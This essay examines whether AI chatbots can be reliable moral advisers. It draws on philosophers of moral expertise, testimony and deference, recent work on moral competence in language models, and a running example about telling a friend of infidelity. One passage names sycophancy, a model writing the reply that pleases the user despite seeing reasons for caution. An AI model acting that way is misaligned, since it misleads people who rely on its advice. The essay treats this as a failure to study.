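# Could an AI system be a reliable ethical adviser? Moral competence, moral sagehood and the evidence on language models

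## What people ask of an ethical adviser

An ethical adviser is anyone or anything that people consult about what they ought to do. They have long turned to friends, parents, priests and newspaper columnists, and now they also turn to chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write from enormous amounts of text. Whether such a program could be a reliable ethical adviser depends partly on how it behaves, which researchers can test. It also depends on what an ethical adviser is for, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

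Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* begins with a typical request for advice on whether to tell a friend that their boyfriend is cheating. Suppose the person asking is Nora, who on Saturday saw her friend Jess's boyfriend, Mark, kissing another woman in a bar. Jess and Mark plan to sign a year's lease on a flat at the end of the month. When a couple they both knew broke up, Jess told Nora that she would always want to know. Nora has never much liked Mark, and she worries that Jess will blame her for the news. She types this into a chatbot and asks what she should do.

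### Four things an adviser can supply

Part of what Nora needs is factual information. She may not know what it costs to back out of a joint lease, or whether Jess and Mark have agreed that they may see other people. A chatbot could help with the first question, but only Jess or Mark could answer the second. Hardly anyone finds it odd to take another person's word on facts like these, even when a moral conclusion depends on them. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, the philosopher Robert Howell (2012) gives the example of someone who accepts that eating meat is wrong on the word of a person who knows more about which animals can suffer. She adopts a moral conclusion by relying on the other person's knowledge of animals.

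An adviser can also point out considerations that Nora missed. She has been weighing loyalty against minding her own business. A friend might remark that the lease will tie Jess to Mark for a year, so keeping quiet until things become clearer has a downside. Or the friend might ask whether Nora would be so keen to speak up if she liked Mark. Nora typed in both the lease and her dislike of Mark herself, but the friend helps her see them as morally relevant features, which are facts that count for or against an act (or, like her dislike, against trusting her own first reaction).

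In *Changing Minds and Hearts*, the philosopher Paulina Sliwa calls this kind of help hermeneutical advice, advice that helps someone make sense of her situation. In her example, Sara has left a consulting job to look after two toddlers. She resents her partner's demands for attention in the evening, but feels guilty about it because he works so hard. A friend observes that Sara works all day too. Sliwa argues that Sara gains a perspective from this, not just a new belief or a new word for what she does. A perspective, in Sliwa's sense, is a set of dispositions to notice certain things, give them weight and respond to them with feeling. Sara now sees her resentment as a fair response to going unappreciated, and her guilt eases.

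An adviser also has to argue from the considerations to a conclusion. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, divides this reasoning into four steps: identify the morally relevant features of the case, connect them with reasons, bring the reasons together in an argument, and reach a conclusion about what to do. In Nora's case, the reasoning might run as follows. Jess is about to sign a lease, and she has said she would want to know. The lease is a reason to speak soon, because Jess would otherwise commit herself under a false belief. Her remark is a reason to think that telling her respects her wishes. Nora's fear of blame weighs less than either reason, so she should tell Jess before the end of the month. Because the advice includes its reasons, Nora can challenge them. She might object that people say such things about other couples but feel differently when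 it happens to them.

Finally, Nora can ask for a verdict, such as "tell her", which may come without an argument. In 2012, Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that would answer any moral question typed into it, much as a map app gives directions. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls such a reply pure moral testimony, a moral claim without supporting reasons. It is the easiest kind of help to follow, but it gives Nora the least to examine.

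The Scientific American article argues that people who take a moral problem to another person often want intimacy more than instruction. That desire may well determine whom Nora talks to, but it does not by itself make anyone's advice on telling Jess better or worse.

### Advice, deference and expertise

From here on, "moral advice" means anything an adviser offers to help someone work out what would be right to do. It can contain any mix of facts, considerations, arguments and verdicts. One way to take such advice is moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim because someone else asserts it, without seeing for oneself why it is true.

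For Howell, whether someone has deferred depends on what sustains their belief. Suppose the chatbot's reply makes Nora think about the lease, and the lease convinces her that she ought to speak. She would still believe this if the chatbot gave the opposite answer tomorrow. The reply prompted her belief but does not sustain it, so she has not deferred. But if Jess asks why she spoke up and Nora can say only that the chatbot recommended it, she has deferred. Two people could therefore receive the same reply and only one of them defer to it.

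Howell also distinguishes types of deference by what the adviser contributes. He imagines someone whose parents ask whether they were good parents. She believes that she must not lie and that she must honour her father and mother, and she asks her priest which duty should take priority. The priest works out an answer from values she already holds. Howell calls this derivative deference and finds it somewhat troubling, more so when the person does not know which values the answer was based on. He is most troubled by foundational deference, where someone adopts a new value that none of her existing values support. Nora's question looks derivative, since she already cares about both honesty and friendship. But she cannot easily tell whether the chatbot weighed those values as she would, or brought in others.

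Howell still accepts that young children must defer if they are to become moral agents at all, and that normal adults should defer when time is short and doing nothing would have dire consequences. He also distinguishes acting on someone's judgement from believing it, and his worry is about believing it. Nora could follow the chatbot's recommendation without deciding whether it is right.

The people worth deferring to, if there are any, would be moral experts, meaning people who are markedly better than most at moral judgement, at moral analysis or at acting well. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A philosopher might analyse Nora's dilemma expertly and be a hopeless friend to Jess. Doing something well also doesn't guarantee the ability to advise on it. Scientific American's article describes experiments with a word search game in which players who got advice from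 the top scorers did no better than players who got it from low scorers. Writers who describe an AI system as a moral expert often have only part of this expertise in mind. *AI as IA* (2025) cites a 2018 proposal by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu for an AI adviser with more information, and more capacity to process it, than any human moral expert. Those advantages would help with analysis and perhaps with judgement, but they have no obvious connection with acting well.

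### Why a right answer is not enough

Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills uses this example to show that someone can do the right thing without doing it for the right reasons. Customers can't tell which motive a shopkeeper has from the change they receive.

Something similar holds for advice. In February 2026 *Nature* published "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models", by Haas and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities. Its central distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, by saying, "You can perform well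 but not understand."

A single answer to Nora's question reveals little about an adviser's competence. Suppose three advisers all say she should tell Jess. The first says this to everybody, on the principle that honesty is the best policy. The second has guessed from Nora's tone that she wants permission to speak. Only the third has thought about the lease and what Jess said. If telling Jess is right, all three do equally well on the question as Nora asked it. Now suppose Jess had said instead that she would never want to know, or that she and Mark had agreed to see other people. The first adviser would still say to tell her, and the second would still give whatever answer Nora seemed to want. The third, who is competent, would at least have to reconsider. But a competent adviser's answer should not change if the only difference is that Nora saw the kiss on a Friday.

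Language models can also reach the right answer by having seen it in training. They learn from a large part of the internet, including many advice columns and the arguments in the comments below them. May worries that models have in effect memorised the standard moral test questions and expert commentary on them. Recall would look like judgement on a common question, such as one about a cheating boyfriend. Asking a model for its reasons is of limited help because, as Lazar notes, current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a problem. Haas and her co-authors therefore propose tests that vary the details of unfamiliar cases.

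Nora might not care which sort of adviser she had if the reply was right, but the distinction matters the next time, when her problem is less familiar. Haas and her co-authors argue that proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence that good performance will hold up at scale. Researchers disagree about whether models have this competence. May does not think current systems do, though he allows that future ones might. Lazar is increasingly confident that models can already recognise and understand the reasons relevant to a single case.

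Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "moral competence". Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a stronger sense, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack competence in that sense. From here on, this report uses the term as May does, to mean giving appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

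Lazar accounts for conduct by dividing competence into two kinds. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical competence is the disposition to take those actions. A person can have either without the other, by knowing what they should do and not doing it, or by acting decently without being able to explain why. An adviser needs both, even though Nora is the one who will have to face Jess, because giving advice is itself an action that can be done badly. A model might recognise every reason for caution in Nora's message and still write the reply that will please her. This tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, is a failure of practical competence even if the model's analysis is good.

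A sage has moral competence, a settled good character and practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and act on it. Both the judgement and the conduct of a sage can therefore guide others. The word has a long history in Greek and Chinese thought. *EudAImonia*, an essay on virtue ethics and AI, stresses that a virtuous character takes repeated practice rather than a single virtuous act, and that in the Aristotelian tradition people learn largely by imitating an admirable person. Nora could ask a sage what to do, but she could also think back to how that person once broke hard news to a friend. According to Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow requires similar qualities before he grants anyone moral authority: wisdom, compassion, trustworthiness, and the ability to stand behind what one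 says.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. After its first stage of training, a model will continue any text plausibly, including cruel or foolish text. In post-training, the developer then adjusts the model to make the kinds of replies it wants more probable, which turns the text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner and set of values. If chatbots tend to sound patient and even-handed about Mark, that is largely because of post-training.

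A system that predicts text may still be able to respond to reasons, because predicting how a thoughtful person would continue a discussion of Nora's problem may require keeping track of what matters in it. Lazar thinks that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding in this way, though he finds it puzzling that they learn good moral reasoning from data that also contain so much bad moral reasoning.

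The prompt is the text that a model receives before it starts to write. It includes Nora's message, anything earlier in the conversation and, usually, company instructions that she never sees. All of it affects the probabilities, and details that have nothing to do with morality can too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses in moral judgement tasks were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

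The same prompt can produce different answers. The software usually picks each next word at random, in proportion to its probability, which is called sampling, and a difference of a word or two early on can change the rest of the reply. If, to use invented figures, 70 in every 100 replies to Nora's message recommended telling Jess and 30 recommended waiting, two people who sent that message would have a 42 per cent chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of receiving opposite advice. Someone who sent it several hundred times would almost certainly find a majority for telling. Lazar asks whether the model's real answer is the single reply or the result on which many replies converge. That is a fair question for a researcher, but Nora asks only once and gets a single reply.

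### Where the views divide

Suppose the chatbot tells Nora to speak to Jess before the lease, and gives good reasons. Some philosophers think good judgement backed by good reasons is enough to make a good adviser, even if the adviser is a program. Others hold that advice should improve Nora's own understanding, so that she sees why she ought to speak and could handle the next such problem with less help. They would prefer a chatbot that drew her attention to the lease and let her reach her own conclusion. Still others object that trustworthy moral advice comes from someone with character and life experience, and a chatbot has never had to raise something like this with a friend.

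People who want only good judgement from an adviser need a way to check it, which is difficult if they can recognise a sound verdict only when they already know what to do. They also need a model that reasons from what matters in a case and gives consistent answers. For people who care most about understanding, more depends on whether users think the reply over or simply obey it. Those who want an adviser with good character must ask whether a model has stable values at all, and whether anyone, human or machine, can judge a betrayal well without having lived through something like it.

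## The view that good judgement backed by good reasons is enough

People want to know whether a doctor's diagnoses are usually right and whether she can explain them. They trust her even if she has never had their illness, and few ask how she treats her friends. Philosophers who think good judgement backed by good reasons is enough would say Nora should judge an adviser the same way, whether it is a friend, a philosopher or a program.

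### Why moral questions reward preparation

In the mid-twentieth century, leading moral philosophers mostly denied that anyone, themselves included, had this kind of expertise. Peter Singer (2015) looks back on the period in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false, and thought it a mistake to look to moral philosophers for guidance. C. D. Broad wrote that it was "no part of the professional business of moral philosophers" to tell people what they ought to do. Singer was a young lecturer at Oxford when he attacked this consensus in a short article, *Moral Experts* (1972).

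Singer gave most attention to an argument by Gilbert Ryle. Ryle had pointed out that nobody can forget the difference between right and wrong as they might forget their French; they can only stop caring about it. He concluded that telling right from wrong is not really a matter of knowledge, and that an honest man is therefore not an expert at anything. Singer replied that Ryle had picked easy examples. Being honest is often simple for anyone who cares about it, but honesty can conflict with charity. If a wealthy man overpays you, you could tell him or give the money to famine relief, and caring about both honesty and charity won't settle which you should do. Nora is in a similar position, since she is stuck because she cares about Jess.

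Singer argued that people could do without this sort of thinking only if their society had a perfect moral code and nobody disputed how to apply it. His example is whether to eat meat. To answer that well, he would need to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and whether giving up meat would leave the world with more food or less. He would then have to decide which of these facts matter and combine them with his moral views. He might do so by estimating the happiness and suffering on each side, by imagining himself in the place of those affected, or by weighing conflicting duties. He would also have to watch for the influence of his own liking for meat. Any of these steps can go wrong, and someone with time, information and practice in moral argument should get them right more often than someone without. Singer's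 conclusion that moral expertise is possible rests only on that comparison.

Jakob Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that almost everyone sometimes delays a decision to think it over. Suppose Nora puts off her decision until Thursday. By then she has looked up what it costs to leave a joint lease, asked herself how much her dislike of Mark is influencing her, and talked the problem over with her sister. Lohmar would say that she is more likely to answer correctly on Thursday than she was on Saturday night. She must have expected this, or she would have had no reason to prepare, and on Thursday she can often say exactly what she had missed. The example also avoids the fear of losing control, a common source of resistance to moral experts, because nobody fears losing control to their later self.

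Lohmar then extends the argument to other people. He imagines an average person who wonders how much to give to charity and who already knows every relevant fact that a moral philosopher does, so any improvement in her judgement must come from something other than learning more facts. He first gives her some of the best hours of her week to think about the question. Next he lets her read what other people with as much time have written, and gives her the training to assess it. Finally she presents her view to people with the same training and revises it until it stands up to their criticism. Lohmar thinks she becomes more reliable at each stage. By the end she has the same advantages as moral philosophers, so if she is now more reliable than she was at the start, moral philosophers are also more reliable than the average person.

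Lohmar argues that philosophers' own biases would matter only if they were both peculiar to philosophers and strong enough to cancel the benefit of reflection and criticism, which he finds unlikely. He also concedes that doing better than average is not quite enough for expertise, since the average person might do worse than chance, though he doubts this. He doesn't claim that moral philosophers are as reliable as engineers or doctors.

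The argument is most convincing about mistakes that Nora would recognise as mistakes, and less convincing when it is extended from one person to another. Nora's values are much the same on Thursday as on Saturday, so if she changes her mind in between, she has probably noticed something. A philosopher who disagrees with her may also have noticed something, or may care about different things. Lohmar's imaginary person gains new skills but keeps her original outlook, while real philosophers did not all start with that outlook.

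### What an adviser has to be good at

Julia Driver (2014), in *Moral Expertise*, argues that some of the dispute about moral experts comes from failing to distinguish expertise in judgement, in practice and in analysis. She uses "expertise in analysis" to mean unusual insight into the nature of morality. She also compares moral expertise to skill in a language, and holds that experts often judge and act automatically. A fluent speaker can hear at once that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks.

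Nora's adviser needs expertise in judgement, but with that alone it would be like the fluent speaker, giving her correct verdicts that she could not examine. To give reasons, it also needs enough skill in analysis to explain why the lease matters, though not what makes acts right or wrong in general. The only expertise in practice it needs is in advising, which Driver mentions in a note as a possible further kind of expertise. On this view, how the adviser behaves towards its own friends is irrelevant. This fits well with Lazar's account of competence as recognising and understanding reasons and being disposed to act on them, because the only act required of Nora's adviser is to give the advice that the reasons support.

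Many writers hold that philosophers understand moral problems better than other people but don't judge them any better. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021) calls this position inconsistent, because someone who understands a problem better should, other things being equal, also judge it better. The article recognises that other things are often not equal, and proposes asking under what conditions philosophers exercise their expertise successfully instead of whether they have it. The same question applies to a chatbot, which may handle a dilemma about a lease better than one about a funeral.

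### Firth's ideal observer and the artificial moral advisor

If sound judgement is what counts, the best adviser would be one whose judgement nothing could distort. The philosopher Roderick Firth described such a figure, the ideal observer, in 1952, though his aim was to explain what moral statements mean. On his theory, "it would be wrong for Nora to keep quiet" means that an ideal observer would react to her silence in a certain way, perhaps by feeling disapproval.

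Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, took Firth's observer as the model for a piece of software. They were struck by how often people fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin end up. Software that knew her values could find out and tell her. It would have some of the ideal observer's properties and lack others:

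| Property | Firth's ideal observer | The artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers the facts that matter by the user's own moral criteria |
| Vivid grasp | Can imagine and use all those facts at once | Can process far more information than a person, but only what those criteria make relevant |
| Disinterest | Favours no person or thing just for being that one | The same, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
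| Dispassion | Forms judgements that emotion does not distort | The same, though it can advise on which emotions suit a situation |
| Consistency | Judges consistently | Gives the same output for the same criteria, facts and type of request |
| Normality | Resembles an average person in every other way | Is not a person, so the user supplies this part |

The difference over knowledge leads to the largest departure from Firth. He gave his observer all the facts because selecting the morally relevant ones would have assumed a moral view, which is what he was trying to explain. Working software needs a way to choose which facts to collect, and Giubilini and Savulescu leave that to the user's values. Its advice is therefore always conditional on those values. Firth's observer would settle whether Nora ought to tell Jess, while the advisor can only work out what her own principles imply. Giubilini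 and Savulescu don't think morality is relative to each person, but they want to respect users' autonomy and see such advice as a practical first step.

Critics of Firth had complained that an observer without passions would lack something essential to morality. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions serve two main purposes in moral judgement, and that software could serve both better. Emotions replace reasoning that people have no time to carry out, and they draw attention to what matters in a situation, but they do both unreliably. Disgust, for example, leads some people to condemn homosexuality without picking out anything morally relevant about it. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that software cannot supply the feeling of approval with which a person endorses a piece of advice. Nora would still need some feeling of her own to make her pick up the phone.

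### Nora's question, put to the advisor

Most of their examples concern shopping and restaurants, but the same steps could be applied to Nora's problem. The advisor would first need to learn her values. Few people have a moral theory they could type in, so it would ask her what she thinks is right in other situations and work out her principles from the answers. It might ask whether a friend should have told Jess that her job was at risk, or whether Nora herself would want to know if her partner were cheating.

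It would then collect facts, such as the date of the signing and the cost of withdrawing from the lease. It couldn't find out whether Jess and Mark have agreed to see other people. But the design allows close friends to share the software so that it can take their values into account. If Jess used it too, it might already have a record of her wish to know.

Next it would rank Nora's options by how well each fits her principles. One simple way would be to weight the principles. Suppose, with invented figures, that her answers give 5 points to respecting what a friend has asked for, 4 to protecting a friend from a serious mistake and 3 to staying out of other people's relationships. Telling Jess satisfies the first two and scores 9, while silence scores 3. If Jess had said instead that she would never want to know, telling her would score 4 and silence 8. So the recommendation changes when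 a morally relevant fact changes. Nora's dislike of Mark doesn't affect the scores unless she enters it as one of her criteria.

Giubilini and Savulescu also imagine linking the advisor to sensors that warn users when their physical state might distort their judgement. They cite a study that found that couples were more aggressive when their blood glucose was low, and suggest that such a warning might lead someone to postpone a discussion. Nora's advisor might tell her to have dinner before she rings Jess.

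Nora might not like the answer. If she had told the advisor that honesty always comes first, it might advise her to tell Jess that she has never liked Mark, which seems needlessly unkind. She could accept the advice or decide that honesty doesn't always come first. Philosophers call the result of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together. In Giubilini and Savulescu's example, the advisor tells a committed utilitarian to give away half his income, and he settles on a third.

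The recommendation depends on the weights, however. Nora asked for advice because she didn't know how to weigh loyalty against minding her own business. If she could say how much each mattered, she would hardly need an adviser. If the software infers the weights from her answers about other cases, that inference largely determines its recommendation. If it had given 10 points to staying out of other people's relationships, it would have recommended silence on the same facts.

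### Whether software can be a moral expert

Giubilini and Savulescu call their advisor a moral expert but do not argue for the label at length. In *Artificial moral experts*, Blanca Rodríguez-López and Jon Rueda (2023) defend the existence of moral experts against the usual doubts. They adopt a definition on which a moral expert knows what people ought to do, or can at least help them see more clearly what they have good moral reasons to do. They answer the objection that ethics contains no objective truths for an expert to know by pointing out that economists and genetic counsellors also rely on value judgements and probabilities, and people still recognise them as experts. Other critics point to disagreement among philosophers. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that different moral theories often lead to the same conclusion, and that many of the remaining disputes are about facts. Where experts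 do disagree, people can consult more than one, as they would about an operation.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda's candidate for an artificial expert is SocrAI, a conversational assistant that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers had proposed but not built. It would supply facts, clarify concepts, check the user's logic, test whether her judgement is ethically plausible, make her aware of her own limitations and advise her on how to carry out her decision. It might detect that by "loyalty" Nora sometimes means standing by Jess and sometimes means keeping out of her affairs. Rodríguez-López and Rueda say SocrAI would qualify as an expert because it would help the user see her reasons. They think they can leave open whether a program really understands anything.

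That definition is broad. A printed list of good questions could also help Nora see her reasons more clearly, but nobody would call the list an expert. SocrAI would also have to pick out what matters in her particular case, which takes moral competence. Rodríguez-López and Rueda give good reasons to think that nothing in the idea of a moral expert rules out software, but researchers have to test a given program to find out whether it has that competence.

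### Does common sense have the last word?

David Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several familiar reasons for doubting philosophers' expertise, including their extreme disagreements and the difficulty of telling who is an expert (the credentials problem). His own objection is that modern moral philosophers treat even a developed theory as ultimately based on common-sense morality, the basic precepts by which ordinary people run their lives. If a theory implied that torturing people for fun was fine, philosophers would reject it because of something everybody knows. Nora has as good a command of common sense as any professor, so it is hard to see what entitles the professor to overrule her.

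Singer does not discuss Archard, but his argument that common moral beliefs often conflict with one another can be used in reply. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a small child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn those who fail to spend a similar amount on saving a child's life in a poor country. Defenders of the traditional doctrine that all human life has equal worth, whatever its quality, also let doctors withdraw a respirator from a patient who has permanently lost consciousness. Singer argues that their justifications depend on a judgement about the quality of that patient's life. People who notice such a conflict have to change at least one of their beliefs, so they cannot rely on common sense alone.

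But Singer admits that an argument like this only presents people with a choice. Someone could restore consistency by deciding that it is all right to leave the child in the pond. Hardly anyone does, because common sense makes that seem so obviously wrong.

Archard therefore seems right about where moral theories get their support. But some people may still be better than others at working out what common sense implies, and he allows philosophers a limited expertise in fully developing a set of moral judgements. Every member of a chess club knows the rules, but some see much further into a position than others. That sort of help is enough for Nora, who already believes that friends should be honest with each other and wants to know what this requires of her before the end of the month. Archard's objection has more force against an adviser who tells her to give up a conviction, such as that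 she owes Jess more than she owes a stranger. Such an adviser may have good arguments, but the adviser's expertise alone gives her no reason to accept the conclusion.

### Advice that repeats the user's mistakes

Starting from Nora's own values avoids that problem, but if her values are mistaken, an adviser with better information will only help her act on them more efficiently.

But many moral errors do not come from bad values. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg (2021), describes a transplant surgeon who took a call at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was half asleep, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. He would surely agree that none of this should affect the decision. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose using surveys and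 machine learning to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial, which is their simpler version of the ideal observer. The system would then correct people by their own standards. Similarly, Nora knows that her dislike of Mark shouldn't count, so an adviser that ignores it is doing what she would want.

Their surveys also suggest a limit to this reply. Many respondents said that transplant centres should consider whether a patient has a record of violent crime, or whether misbehaviour caused the kidney disease. Other people think it unfair to hold these factors against a patient. Both sides could be well informed, clear-headed and impartial. If one of them is still wrong, removing ignorance, confusion and bias will not correct the error.

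Giubilini and Savulescu propose moral filters to deal with users who have bad values. A panel of moral experts would set basic limits, for instance that the advisor must not recommend killing or stealing, and users could apply their own principles within them. They point out that liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life without requiring everyone to agree on the foundations of ethics. The filters would sometimes block good advice, as when someone could save a starving person only by stealing, but Giubilini and Savulescu expect such cases to be very rare. They also hope that unexpected answers will lead users to reconsider their principles.

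Suppose, though, that Nora's brother had seen the kiss. He thinks that a man's affairs are his own business and that women who find out only make a scene. A filter against killing or stealing would not exclude these views. The advisor would tell him to keep quiet, and he would see no reason to reconsider, because he expected that answer and his principles and judgements already fit together. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge the difficulty when they say that users would assess the advice by the same moral criteria that produced it. The panel could tighten the filters enough to exclude his views, but his advice would then rest on the panel's values, and he would lose some of the autonomy that the design was supposed to protect.

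It might be better to argue with the brother. Rodríguez-López and Rueda prefer SocrAI partly because they think Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor leaves its users too passive. SocrAI could ask him whether he would want to know if his own girlfriend were cheating. If he said yes, he would have to resolve a conflict like the one about the child in the pond. If he said no, SocrAI would have little more to offer, because its designers want it to take no moral position of its own. A friend with good judgement would tell him he was wrong about women and explain why.

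## The view that advice should help people understand, not tell them what to do

Nobody thinks less of people for trusting a weather forecast without studying the pressure charts. Taking someone's word on a moral question seems different. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) discusses an example from Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has recently realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers find this odd, even if the friend is right. Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* similarly contrasts being told that it is raining with being told that a war is unjust.

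Philosophers call this difference an asymmetry between moral and non-moral testimony. If it is real, an adviser that gave Nora only correct verdicts would still fail her in some way.

### Why a verdict differs from a forecast

Sarah McGrath, who wrote *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), later argued that the asymmetry is a problem for moral realists, who think that moral facts hold whatever anyone believes about them. In a passage that Sliwa quotes, McGrath argues that if some moral facts are deep and unobvious, some people should be better placed than others to discover them. Relying on those people should then seem no stranger than relying on a scientist or a geographer. It does seem stranger, and realists need to explain why.

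They might say that moral experts are hard to identify and often disagree. But as Hills points out, the same doubts apply to Nora's own judgement, so they cannot be why she ought to rely on it. Howell imagines losing his memory and finding out what he used to believe. He should take his former self's word that his wife's name is Lanie, but adopting his former belief that abortion is wrong seems much more dubious, even though his former self had no motive to deceive him. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. That would not explain what is wrong with relying on Google Morals, Howell's imaginary app, if everyone knew it was reliable.

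A tradition going back to Kant holds that people must make moral judgements for themselves. In 2006, Julia Driver noticed that this appeal to autonomy applies equally to art, since a critic who borrows a colleague's opinion of a painting raises the same worry. Driver thought two other facts might better explain why deference seems more troubling in ethics. It is harder to qualify as an expert on morality than on art, and people take moral norms to be more binding, so borrowing a moral judgement is more serious. Howell doubts that deference reduces anyone's autonomy at all. Nora could choose whether to consult the chatbot and whether to follow its advice.

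Hills's own explanation is that a bare verdict would leave Nora knowing that she ought to tell Jess without understanding why. Hills describes moral understanding as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can get from the reason to the conclusion and from the conclusion back to the reason, and she can do both again in a similar case. If Nora understands why she should speak before the lease, she will also have some idea what to do when a colleague is about to leave a secure job for a company that Nora knows is running out of money. If she had only heard "tell her", she might not notice that the two cases are alike. People acquire these abilities through practice, so they usually don't get them from testimony.

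Hills thinks that understanding also affects the moral worth of what Nora does. In her variant of Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. The reasons that make it right played no part in his choice, so Hills thinks his action is right but not morally worthy. Howell disagrees. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. She knows this from the priest, but he is not her reason for being honest.

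Howell also doubts that people who defer lose only understanding. His character Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google Morals questions such as whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and works out the rest from the answers. He can justify his conclusions at length. Ursula cannot explain hers, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks, and concludes that the trouble with beliefs acquired by deferring is that they are isolated from the believer's character. Nora, for example, might accept that she ought to tell Jess but feel no inclination to do it. Hills replies that the feelings may come later, and that beliefs people reach on their own can be just as isolated. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* raises a different objection to Hills, that her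 six abilities leave no room for the importance of first-hand experience.

Hills and Howell would both want Nora to get more than a verdict. But Howell's cases suggest that even an excellent explanation may not be enough if it does not move her emotionally.

### When taking someone's word is the better choice

Sliwa thinks that examples like Eleanor's are misleading. Whether eating meat is wrong is so controversial that Eleanor has little reason to expect any one friend to be reliable about it, and taking a friend's word on an equally disputed question outside morality would be just as unwise. Sliwa also discusses Sam, who sees a child drowning and rings a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save it. It is disturbing that Sam needed to ask, but since he didn't know, ringing the friend was a good idea.

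Ordinary requests for moral advice rarely look like this. In one of Sliwa's examples, Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl in her class, and Susan can't tell whether they are teasing her or bullying her. She may be too ready to excuse them because they are her friends. Even if she knows this, she doesn't know how much to correct for it, and she may overreact to harmless jokes if she tries. Sliwa thinks Susan should rely on the judgement of someone who doesn't share her bias. Nora could also overcorrect, and persuade herself to say nothing because she is trying to be fair to Mark.

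Some people are also better at drawing certain moral distinctions, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Hills recounts the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. When women told him that certain men were sexist, he couldn't always see why. Jones thinks he should have believed them anyway.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, and that deferring to a moral expert is therefore sometimes admirable and even required. Suppose Jess were signing the lease in an hour, and Nora knew that an adviser got such questions right more often than she did. If Nora insisted on working out the answer herself, Jess would suffer the consequences of any mistake Nora made.

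Hills accepts that some people should defer. A temperate person would stop at one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to copy her. Similarly, people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Hills and Sliwa agree that deference is sometimes the right choice, and disagree mainly about whether it still falls short of an ideal. Nora has a lot at stake and some reason to distrust herself, but she has until the end of the month, so she seems to have good reason to ask for advice and then argue with it.

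### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two rules for using an AI system that is more reliable than the person consulting it. Its examples come from fields such as medicine and finance, but Nora could apply either rule to her own question.

Lange uses the name AI preemptionism for the rule that the system's output replaces the user's reasons. Its defenders argue that if the system has a better track record than Nora, mixing in her own judgement will probably make the result worse. On this view, when the chatbot's answer is that she should tell Jess, she should believe that answer and stop weighing the lease against her fear of blame. Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which Nora adds the output to the reasons she already has.

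The two rules can leave Nora with very different degrees of confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that on questions like this the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, Nora's sister 70 per cent and Nora 60 per cent, and that they make their mistakes independently. The chatbot recommends telling Jess, while Nora and her sister both lean towards waiting. If Nora lets the chatbot's answer replace everything else, she should be 80 per cent confident that she ought to tell Jess. If she counts all three opinions, starting from even odds, the odds in favour of telling are 4 to 1 from the chatbot, 3 to 7 from her sister and 2 to 3 from herself. These multiply to 8 to 7, or about 53 per cent, which is close enough to even that one more relevant fact could settle the question. If the chatbot had agreed with her, it might have picked up her leaning from her message, in which case its agreement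 would be very weak evidence.

Lange worries that a system's general success will lead users to assume that it has already accounted for what they know. Because the system shows no hesitation or self-doubt, they may also miss signs of a mistake that they would notice in a human expert. And if they replace their own reasons with an unexplained output, they have nothing left to reason from.

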